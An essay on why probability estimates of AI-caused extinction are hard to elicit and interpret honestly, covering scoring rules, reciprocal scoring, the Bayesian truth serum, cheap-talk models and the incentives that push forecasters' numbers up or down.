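In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

One basis for a forecast is induction from similar past events. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Political events are harder to forecast this way, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro had precedents, such as failed negotiations or countries leaving international agreements. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence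 or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think human extinction from AI is much less like past events than any of Tetlock's examples.

A forecaster could also deduce the risk from a reliable theory, as is possible for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalents for AI use rough guesses about the human brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need. Those guesses are much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

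The remaining option is for forecasters to ask for trust based on their past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would start preparing, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different kind.

The same applies to low estimates, since no reference class, theory or track record supports 0.01% any better than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is asymmetric, because people use high estimates to justify restricting what others may do, and a government ought to be able to explain such restrictions. This is a reasonable principle for governments, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how large the risk is, because a lack of support for a 10% estimate doesn't show that the risk is zero.

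They don't entirely follow this argument themselves. They write that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own threshold for optimism at around 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Both statements depend on a view of how large the risks are. A reader of the essay asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions, and it does. Their argument is a good reason to treat anyone's estimate as weak evidence about the world, but not a reason to move towards the low estimates.

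### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could systematically exaggerate very small risks and still have an excellent track record, and that no realistic amount of data would reveal the exaggeration.

Their example has two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a large set of events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows every true chance and reports it. G also knows them but never says less than 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets a forecast of 1%. They estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better average score with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

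The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there only slightly. Averaged over all events, G's log penalty is worse by about 0.000025. Chance in which events occur makes each forecaster's average score vary far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave constant factors out of their estimate. With those included, the log figure comes to about two billion, so on their assumptions the log score performs worse than they estimate.

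But they assume that F and G forecast *different* events. In a forecasting tournament, people usually answer the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on every event with a true chance above 1%, so luck on those events cancels out and only the rarer events affect the difference between their scores.

For the log score, the calculation goes as follows:

- On an event with a true chance P below 1%, G's expected penalty is worse than F's by about P ln(P ÷ 0.01) + 0.01 − P. Averaged over chances spread evenly from 0 to 1%, this is 0.0025.
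- The difference between their penalties varies from one rare event to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.05, mostly because G does better than F whenever a rare event actually happens.
- After N rare events, F's lead averages 0.0025N and has a standard deviation of 0.05√N. F is ahead with 95% probability when the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives √N = 32.9 and N of about 1,100.
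- Only one event in a hundred is rare, so this takes about 110,000 events altogether.

The Brier score gives similar results. The average difference on a rare event is 0.000033 and the standard deviation is 0.00058, so N is about 800.

| How F and G are compared | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Different events, with the constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
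| Same events | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Same events, counting only those with a true chance below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

A rough check confirms the last row. Among 1,000 events with chances spread evenly below 1%, about five should happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. That difference is usually large enough to detect. The exact requirement is somewhat higher than the table suggests, because the bell curve fits only loosely when so few events happen.

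An organiser could detect whether forecasters exaggerate the probability of unlikely events by asking them all the same thousand or so questions about such events. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor call the exaggeration "empirically undetectable", but they also compare a forecaster who says 1% with one who says one in a million. If 300 comparable events all failed to happen, that result would have had only a 5% chance by the first forecaster's estimate.

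The claim is partly right. Nobody can detect this kind of error by comparing average scores from different sets of questions, and an ordinary tournament asks too few questions about rare events. Smaller probabilities are also harder to test, since it would take about 30,000 cases without the event to cast the same doubt on a forecast of one in 10,000. The main obstacle is the lack of similar events. The arithmetic would be manageable with suitable questions, but the thousand questions would have to resemble extinction from AI closely enough for skill to carry over.

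Narayanan and Kapoor say that track records are extremely sensitive to underestimates. This is partly true with the log score. On average, it penalizes saying one in a million when the truth is 1% about eight times as much as saying 1% when the truth is one in a million. The Brier score penalizes the two mistakes equally.

### Does the log score reward the high end of a range?

This asymmetry doesn't make it rational for a forecaster with only a range in mind to report the higher end, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it does. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The expected log penalty is linear in the true risk, so only the average of the three values matters, and the best report is that average, 3.7%. The Brier score gives the same answer.

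In this case, reporting the high end (10%) is worse than reporting the median (1%), because it would raise the expected log penalty by 0.028 instead of 0.022.

In a footnote to the same passage, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the best report is the mean, but they suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call their true belief. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, the mean can be well above the median, which would surprise someone who expected a typical value. The mean isn't inflated, because across many questions like this one, the forecaster should expect the event to happen 3.7% of the time. Real people may still report more than the mean out of loss aversion or fear of the infinite penalty, but that would depart from the best strategy.

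*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh et al., 2025) proposes a way to reward forecasters for honestly reporting a range instead of a single number. The decision-maker first tells forecasters the possible rules for turning a range into a decision, such as averaging it or preparing for the worst case, and then picks one at random when scoring. This could deal with the vagueness of many p(doom) estimates, but it still needs an outcome to score them against.

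### Predicting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring does away with the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following procedure:

1. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them at random into two teams that have no contact with each other.
2. Everyone researches the question and submits a forecast.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
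4. Each person earns more the closer their own forecast is to the other team's median.

The organiser can pay everyone within days, even for a question about the year 2100. If each team expects the other to look hard for the truth, its best guess at the other's median is its own best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, one that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

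Forecasters rewarded for agreeing could settle on a Schelling point other than their honest best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it reaches the same answer, only agreement on 500 million is stable.

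The method can go wrong if forecasters are lazy, if friends on opposite teams agree on an answer, or if one person knows something the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues think large teams solve the last problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But the median moves only if a person who finds the article persuades many teammates.

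Forecasters may also know what the other team tends to think. In the model Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster's best report is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. The weights depend on how much they care about the truth and how large the prize is. If someone's credence is 5%, they expect the others to say 1%, and the prize matters to them three times as much as the truth, their best report is 2%. If they expected the others to say 20%, it would be a little over 16%. In both cases, a larger prize would move the report further from their credence.

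The model avoids this by assuming that forecasters have no information except their own unbiased research. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call it "critical" that nobody knows the other team's starting beliefs. If one team thinks the other is full of hawks obsessed with biological war, it can copy the hawks' answers. For p(doom), other forecasters' beliefs are easy to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that once a tournament has published its median, forecasters in the next one can start from that figure and adjust it slightly. Their answers would then agree more closely without anyone having learned anything about AI.

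### How well has reciprocal scoring done?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all of which would resolve within the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The third group entered a random draw.

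On the main measure, the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group, and both clearly beat the group without an accuracy incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). This is encouraging evidence that people work just as hard for this kind of prize. But Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting a panel of known experts, though the method was designed for predicting another group like their own. They could reasonably treat the experts' answers as a stand-in for the truth, and they had plenty of data on every question.

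In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19, and their answers were fairly similar. This agreement shows that the method is practical but not that it is accurate, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies the government didn't adopt.

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) scored people against a combination of everyone's forecasts and found this competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and others in which such a rule improved forecasts of low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did. This is the most relevant result for extinction, but those forecasters had better information about their rare events than anyone has about AI takeover.

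The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in 2022 for questions about AI and other risks beyond 2030. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, reports that good reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but that nobody knows whether this holds over decades. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small group who have discussed forecasts a lot, so they may have already known one another's opinions.

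### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. It is for multiple-choice questions, so an organiser would have to ask something like "Is your p(doom) above or below 10%?" Each person picks an answer and also predicts what share of people will pick each one. They earn more if their prediction is accurate and if their own answer is "surprisingly common", or more common than people predicted on average. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people chose when the average prediction was 25%.

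This encourages honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more widespread than others think it is. Suppose people whose p(doom) is above 10% expect 60% of respondents to say "above", while everyone else expects 30% to. A person in the first group expects the average prediction for "above" to be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%. That is lower than the 60% they expect to say it, so they expect "above" to be surprisingly common and do best by giving that answer, which is the truth. A person in the second group expects 70% to say "below" and the average prediction for "below" to be 61%, so they also do best by answering truthfully.

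*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) explains that a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice whatever anyone else does, but that without an observable outcome honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning it is each respondent's best choice if the others are honest. Respondents may also find a dishonest equilibrium that pays at least as well.

Two further conditions can weaken the reward for honesty when people report p(doom). According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec found that the reward shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. AI Impacts has already published the share of researchers who answer at least 10%, which was 51%. If everyone expects that share again and the prediction is correct, neither answer is surprisingly common, so honesty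 earns nothing extra. The second condition matches Yudkowsky's complaint that people who give the same number often have very different models behind it.

The experimental support is also weaker than it looks. The mechanism is hard to explain, so most researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to give real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77%. Those who were asked hypothetically but heard the honesty message said 47%. But the message could have had this effect even without truth serum scoring. Lehmann found only limited evidence that the scoring itself works, mainly from an experiment in which people who saw their scores but never heard the message gradually stopped claiming to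 recognise made-up names.

Some evidence also suggests that scoring people against each other can backfire. Gao and others tested peer prediction, a simpler method related to the truth serum, in a repeated game. Participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful. The flat fee had an advantage because the game was unusually easy to manipulate and telling the truth took no effort. Still, people who discuss p(doom) with one another for years have far more opportunity to settle on a shared answer than strangers in an online experiment, and they could do so without intending to deceive anyone.

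Agreement reached in this way may be mistaken for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. They would therefore combine reciprocal scoring with short-range questions about early warning signs, which organisers can score against what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones over forecasting extinction. But the milestones that are easy to score can be too narrow to matter much. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with a 96% forecast on the site Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

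## Reasons to overstate or understate the risk

Nobody pays people to give an honest p(doom), but many of them gain or lose depending on the number they give. Tim Tyler made this point on LessWrong in 2009 and 2010. He wrote that anyone curious about "p(DOOM)" should hesitate to ask a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wants their money to save the world, referring to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Other readers voted his 2010 comment down to minus four.

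Tyler argued that the more danger people see, the more often they found organisations to fight it, so the founders tend to be those with the highest estimates. Once an organisation exists, he said, it tries to grow, as most do. Donors give in proportion to how likely they think doom is, so the organisation will promote a high number. Tyler accused nobody of lying and allowed that such a group might even help save the world, but he thought it a very bad source for the actual probability.

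The argument combines selection with incentive, and selection can bias estimates even when everyone is honest. Suppose a hundred people study a danger, their estimates centre on 1%, and they typically differ from that by a factor of three in the odds. The highest estimate will be around 15%. If the person who holds it founds an organisation, they will sincerely believe that estimate, but it will be about fifteen times too high if the group as a whole was right. A listener can correct for this by asking how many people studied the same question and did not found an organisation. Correcting for the incentive is harder, because the listener needs some idea of how far the organisation would distort its estimate to raise money.

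One reader agreed that these organisations were a biased source and that people should look elsewhere too, but thought humanity too ignorant and irrational for anyone to give a stable probability on such a question. The reader thought it was a better criticism that the organisations' work would probably make no difference. The organisations themselves described the risks as complex and hard to prevent, so the reader considered their efforts likely to be either futile or unnecessary. Tyler disagreed and thought people could act together against most of the risks. Another participant compared the task to a lone swimmer trying to slow an oil tanker.

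The point about futility weakens Tyler's argument more than anyone in the thread seems to have noticed. A sensible donor cares how much their money would reduce the risk, so a danger that is 99% certain whatever anyone does is a poor cause. A fundraiser who cared only about money would choose a number high enough to frighten people but low enough to leave them some hope. Yudkowsky's estimate, above 95%, looks too high to maximise donations, though it isn't quite a reason to withhold them, because he does propose a remedy, an international halt.

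Tyler's steps also apply to the people who build AI. People who found a company think the venture is worth the risk, and most investors don't want to hear that the product might kill them.

### Who gains from which number

Critics more often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger than of playing it down. A frightening estimate makes a product sound powerful, and it strengthens the case for regulation that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Dario Amodei thought AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". That October David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the Californian safety law his company had backed exempts firms with less than $500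 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In January 2026 Huang said that chief executives who ask governments for AI rules have a conflict of interest.

People who accuse others of overstating the risk have interests as well. Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows AI down. Marc Andreessen, who put his p(doom) at zero in 2024, runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and in 2025 he helped launch a political fund that opposes strict AI laws. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have a particular reason to give low estimates. They can't recall a model once it is released, so a rule against releasing dangerous models would affect them most. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, which had released its models openly, complained in November 2025 that people were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated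 out of existence".

Academics have less money at stake, but a high estimate can attract grants for safety research and a low one protects the reputation of their field. Authors on both sides also have books to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares would contradict *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* if they decided the risk was 2%, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to justify an estimate of 50% to readers of their book *AI Snake Oil*.

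Nearly everyone who estimates the risk has some interest in the answer, which is a reason to suspect their estimate but doesn't show that it is biased. Data on how much such interests distort forecasts come mostly from finance. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) reviews evidence that analysts who had made more optimistic forecasts went on to have better careers than equally accurate colleagues. The paper's own model of partisan forecasting predicts that a reward for bias distorts a forecast more when the forecaster has good private information, and less when the public has good information. This is worrying for AI, because the best-informed people work for the companies and the public has little information to check their estimates against. Other studies in the review found that competition between analysts and concern for their personal reputations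 both reduce the bias.

### What a biased adviser can still convey

Listeners can still learn from an adviser they know is biased. Economists study this situation with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that nobody can verify and that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

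Suppose a minister wants to set the strictness of AI regulation, on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to an expert's credence in catastrophe. The expert wants rules 0.1 stricter than that, and the minister knows this. Before hearing from the expert, the minister thinks the expert's credence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose an expert's credence in catastrophe is 0.3, but she wants the rules a minister would set if it were 0.4. She has a reason to report 0.4. If the minister expects this and subtracts 0.1, she has a reason to report 0.5, and so on, so exact honesty can't last. She can still credibly report a range, if the ranges are wide enough that reporting the next one up would lead to stricter rules than she wants.

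Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works out the ranges for equally likely values. A minister who hears a range sets the rules at its midpoint. An expert whose credence lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting one or the other, so the strictness she wants must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If b is her bias and m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on are the boundaries, this gives

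mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ = (mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges, the lowest has width 1/N − 2(N − 1)b, which must be positive. With a bias of 0.1, at most two ranges fit, because the lowest would have width 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 with two ranges but 0.33 − 0.4 = −0.07 with three. The expert can say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the minister sets the rules at 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. An expert with a credence of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

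| Expert's bias | Messages that survive | Boundaries | Average information | Typical error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 2.06 bits | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 1.40 bits | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0 bits | 0.29 |

As a known bias grows, it thus makes a report less precise before making it worthless. Even a modest bias loses a lot of information, though. At a bias of 0.1, the report conveys less than one bit of everything the expert understands about AI. Shapira claims to get about that much by asking for a p(doom), though his explanation doesn't require any bias. The expert also doesn't benefit on average from the lost information, because the minister allows for the bias either way.

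The ranges are narrowest at the end of the scale opposite the expert's bias. Someone with a slight bias of 0.02 towards alarm can credibly distinguish 3% from 10%, but her "65%" and "99%" mean the same thing. For someone with an equal bias towards reassurance, the lowest message covers everything from 0 to 36%. If listeners thought Yampolskiy biased towards alarm and LeCun towards reassurance, then on this model they should not take 99.99% or 0.01% as precise estimates. The same model explains why people trust statements against interest. When the expert with a bias of 0.1 towards alarm says "low", her message carries 1.7 bits of information, compared with 0.5 when she says "high".

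Dean remarks that the sender could just as well use the names of football teams, since the words themselves don't matter. "50%" may mean only "above 0.3". Some executives don't give a number. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that his is above zero and "big enough to take seriously", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a similar answer. The model predicts coarse answers from people with a known interest, but we would also expect them from people who have no idea or who are being cautious for legal reasons.

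Some speakers can't credibly send even a coarse message. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that a sender who wants the same action whatever the facts can't convey anything by cheap talk. A campaigner who would want AI stopped whether the risk was 1% or 90% is in this position, and so is a lobbyist who would oppose regulation at either figure. A listener who hears their estimates learns only which policy they favor, and probably knew that already. Cheap talk also always has an equilibrium in which the sender talks at random and the receiver pays no attention, so two people whose interests agree almost perfectly may still fail to communicate if the listener has already decided that p(doom) estimates are noise.

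### Where the model fits AI experts badly

The calculation depends on the minister knowing which way the expert leans, and people dispute which way AI companies lean. Anthropic's warnings are admissions against interest if it gains from calm, but they are what anyone would expect if it gains from fear. In the model with a bias of 0.1, hearing "high" should move the minister's estimate to 0.65 if the expert leans towards alarm and to 0.85 if she leans towards reassurance. Sacks and Amodei were in effect arguing about which case applies to Anthropic.

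Another simplification is that the expert in the model has only one listener. A chief executive's p(doom) reaches investors, regulators, job applicants and journalists all at once, and an answer that suits one group may alarm another. A mixed audience can make speakers more honest than the model predicts, because no single exaggeration pleases everybody, but it can also lead them to avoid a definite answer.

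Models of cheap talk assume that speakers lose nothing by lying, which is doubtful for most researchers. Many would feel ashamed to report 50% while believing 5%, and colleagues who know their views might notice. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) treats cheap talk as one extreme and models in which people can withhold information but can't lie as the other. In between, where lying is possible but unpleasant, speakers inflate their reports by an amount that a listener can estimate and subtract. This correction works best for low credences, because people with high credences have little room to inflate on a scale that stops at 100%, so their answers bunch together near the top.

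Real listeners are also less shrewd than the minister. Someone who takes "above 10%" from a headline at face value doesn't adjust for the speaker's interests, so exaggeration sways them, and a speaker who expects a naive audience has more reason to exaggerate. The model also assumes that the expert knows her own credence precisely, which few people who give a p(doom) would claim. And it includes only one message, whereas real experts expect to speak again and care about their reputations.

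### Looking well informed and standing out

An expert with no interest in policy may still report a probability higher or lower than the one she believes if she cares about her reputation as a forecaster. Marinovic and colleagues analyse two such reputational motives together, building on earlier work by Ottaviani and Sørensen. In their model, forecasters share public information, each also has private information, and the outcome eventually becomes known.

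Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive make a better example than p(doom), because we will eventually learn whether they were right. Suppose everybody expects it in 2040. One forecaster's own research suggests 2030, and she gives it the same weight as the common view, so her honest forecast is 2035.

Suppose a forecaster's research points to 2030 but, after allowing for the later date that most people expect, she thinks 2035 is most likely. If she announces 2035, onlookers who think she is honest will work out that her research pointed to 2030. She would look better informed if they thought it had pointed to 2035, the date she expects to be right, so she has a reason to announce 2037 or 2038 instead. Onlookers eventually catch on, and if she cares only about her reputation, they stop believing her exact forecasts. She can then credibly tell them only that her research points to an earlier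 date than expected, not how much earlier. Marinovic and colleagues call it a paradox that wanting to seem a good forecaster makes people poor forecasters.

A prize for the most accurate forecast gives her a reason to move away from her rivals' forecasts instead, because winners share it. Most rivals cluster towards 2040. If she moves a little from 2035 towards 2030, she hardly reduces her chance of being right, but fewer people would share the prize with her if she is. When everyone reasons this way, she announces about 2034.

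The two motives cancel out in this example when she gives reputation one-fifth of the weight and the prize the rest. If she gives reputation more weight than that, she shades her forecast towards the common view. While reputation has less than half the weight, anyone who understood her motives could still work out her honest forecast from the one she announced, so shading by itself destroys no information. Once reputation has half the weight or more, her forecast can no longer reveal exactly what she knows.

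Marinovic and colleagues used 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth, published in Business Week between 1972 and 2004, to estimate how much weight forecasters gave their private information. They estimated a weight of about 0.27, whereas an unbiased forecaster would have used 0.13. The forecasters seem to have exaggerated to stand out, but they could also have been overconfident. If they started from different assumptions about the economy, the estimate also overstates their tendency to exaggerate.

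Unlike forecasts of economic growth, P(doom) estimates can't be checked in time to judge the forecasters. Marinovic and colleagues note that without an observed outcome, forecasters who care only about reputation would repeat what everyone already believes, because any departure could only suggest that their information was poor. Among AI researchers, the safe answer might be 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, while in other groups it would be zero or 80%.

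But this holds only for people who are unsure how good their own information is. Someone who knows their information is good has a reason to depart from the common view, because onlookers take a bold forecast as a sign of confidence. In a model by the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, onlookers judge a manager by decisions alone, without seeing the results, much as someone judging a p(doom) must. Managers in the model exaggerate what they know at first. Later they become reluctant to change course, because a change would show that they had been wrong.

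No one will collect a prize for having been right about extinction, but journalists and podcast hosts give attention immediately, and they give more of it to an estimate of 99% or 0.01% than to one of 7%. In the original contest, exaggeration is limited because a forecaster who strays too far from the evidence loses, whereas in a contest for attention the only limit is that a speaker may eventually look foolish.

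*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory experiment on how far people follow these incentives. Participants reported private information to evaluators, who judged how well informed they were by comparing each report with the outcome. As the theory predicts, participants told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that they were honest. But many also told the truth when misreporting would have served them better. Evaluators tended to mistake accuracy for honesty, which reduced the temptation to misreport.

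### The honest adviser who keeps quiet

Being thought biased can be worse for an adviser than being thought badly informed. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist advising a policy maker. She isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Because racists also oppose affirmative action, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist if she reports her conclusion, and will discount her advice on everything else. So she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgement, purely because she wants her honest advice to count in future.

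In the model, the true state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser has a signal that is right with some probability, say 80%. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always wants the decision maker to believe in state 1. To apply this to AI, suppose state 1 means that AI is very dangerous and the decision maker thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or biased.

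If good advisers tell the truth and biased advisers always say "dangerous", then only a good adviser says "safe", and hearing it lowers the listener's probability of danger from 50% to 20%. Hearing "dangerous" raises it only to 60%, because the warning may have come from a biased adviser. The warning also reduces the listener's trust that the adviser is good from 50% to 33%. If the danger then turns out to be real, trust recovers only to 44%, so an honest adviser who gives a correct warning still ends up less trusted than before.

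A good adviser who cares enough about her future influence will sometimes say "safe" when her signal indicates danger. Warnings then become an even surer sign of bias, so biased advisers find them less useful and give fewer of them. If advisers care enough about their reputations, the listener learns nothing in any equilibrium. Morris also finds some benefits, since the same concern restrains biased advisers and helps listeners learn whom to trust. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm depends on the details.

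Researchers may withhold either low or high estimates to avoid seeming biased. If listeners suspect that industry pays researchers to play down the risk, a researcher who thinks it is 0.1% may keep her estimate to herself to avoid sounding like a lobbyist. A researcher who thinks the risk is 40% has the same problem if listeners suspect that companies exaggerate it for profit. This motive differs from loyalty to a group, although both may lead a researcher to state the same number.

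Morris's result holds only if future advice matters more to the adviser than the present decision, which can't be true of people who expect AI to kill everyone soon. A researcher with a p(doom) of 80% for the next five years has little to gain from protecting her influence in 2040, while one who puts it at 1% expects to give advice for decades and has good reason to guard her credibility. So people with high estimates, at least over short time spans, should be less likely to stay silent for this reason than people with low or middling ones. This doesn't make the high estimates more accurate, but it suggests that where warnings arouse suspicion, the people holding back are mostly the moderately worried.

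### Public and anonymous, new and established

These motives affect estimates differently, so we should be able to tell them apart by comparing what people say under their own names with what they say anonymously, and by comparing newcomers with established figures.

| What the speaker wants | Estimates given by name, compared with anonymous ones | Newcomers, compared with established figures |
|---|---|---|
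| To look well informed, while unsure how good their information is | closer to the expected answer | closer to the expected answer |
| To look well informed, while sure that their information is good | further from it | further from it, and readier to change their minds |
| To stand out | further from it | further from it, if they need the attention more |
| To avoid seeming biased | shifted away from whatever biased people say | shifted more, because listeners don't yet trust them |
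| To influence policy | little different | depends on jobs and investments, not on age |

The entry on trust follows from Morris's numbers. If listeners are already 95% sure that an adviser is good, a warning reduces their trust only to 90%. Hinton would therefore lose much less trust than a doctoral student for saying the same thing. Anonymity doesn't remove the motive to exaggerate in order to influence policy, but anonymous surveys are usually large, so one answer has little effect. In the latest AI Impacts survey, a person who wrote 90% instead of 10% would have raised the mean by about a twentieth of a percentage point.

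The evidence from economic forecasters is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters varied more than the named forecasts in Business Week. If forecasters are honest when anonymous, they must move their public forecasts towards the consensus, which contradicts the exaggeration in the Business Week data. Marinovic and colleagues suspect instead that forecasters exaggerate more in the anonymous survey. Forecasters also often send an anonymous survey the figure they have already prepared for publication, so the comparison may show little about honesty. Several studies found that younger analysts stay closer to the consensus, and one found that older, established forecasters are more extreme and less accurate. Both results suggest that newcomers are cautious to avoid harming reputations they are still building.

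No one seems to have properly tested whether AI experts give different estimates in public than in private, which would mean asking the same people for the same probability twice, once by name and once anonymously. Public estimates look more extreme than survey answers. Well-known people have given estimates from zero to 99.99%, while only a quarter of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 25% or more. Experts competing for attention could produce this difference, but it would also appear if everyone were honest and journalists preferred to call the people with the most startling views.

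People who have left AI companies offer another rough comparison, since they have less to lose by giving a high estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said 70–80% in 2025, and David Duvenaud, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, said 85%. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic who still worked there, said 0–10% that same year. Employment could be keeping estimates down, but the same pattern would appear if frightened people resign, and Marcus Williams reportedly gave his conditional 70% while working at OpenAI. Estimates from the same people before and after they left would help separate the two explanations, provided they answered the same question both times.

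## Numbers as marks of group membership

People can also gain or lose standing among friends and colleagues by the number they give. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the AI safety community a bit insular and suggest that its members now use a high p(doom) to show their "identity and commitment to the cause". They offer this as an impression and cite no data. Yudkowsky's comparison of these estimates to astrological signs is also an impression offered without data.

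Speakers who want to show that they belong to a group only need to give an estimate in its usual range, but those who want to show commitment have to go higher than other members, so the usual estimate would gradually rise. An estimate of 99.99% looks more like a show of commitment, though the person giving it may simply feel that sure.

Some members of the community make a similar charge. One critic on LessWrong called p(doom) a shibboleth, after the biblical story in which soldiers identified their enemies by how they pronounced that word. The critic argued that gossip carries only a few bits of information, so when new research comes out, people pass on that p(doom) went up or down and forget why. In the critic's account, the number then becomes part of how people see themselves, disconnected from the reasons behind it.

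The comparison is slightly off, because the soldiers' test worked only while the enemy couldn't pronounce the word, and anyone can say "50%". Having an answer ready may be a better mark of membership than the number itself. Someone who replies "about 20%" or "about 2%" without asking what counts as doom has probably spent time with people who often ask the question.

Very low estimates can also signal group membership. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't cover the reasons for underestimating the risk, but they remark that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies that members of this rival camp must give a tiny number. Marc Andreessen answered zero, the obvious choice for anyone who wants to show that they dismiss doomsayers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that people arguing online have begun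 to call each other "doomer" and "accelerationist". These labels make it harder to change an estimate, because a person who goes from 40% to 4% now seems to be changing sides.

### Three people who say 50%

Imagine three members of the AI safety community each give a p(doom) of 50%. Nora privately thinks the risk is 5% but says 50% so that her colleagues won't doubt her. Omar believes 50% because the people whose judgement he trusts do. Priya worked through the arguments, arrived at 50%, and is pleased that her friends approve.

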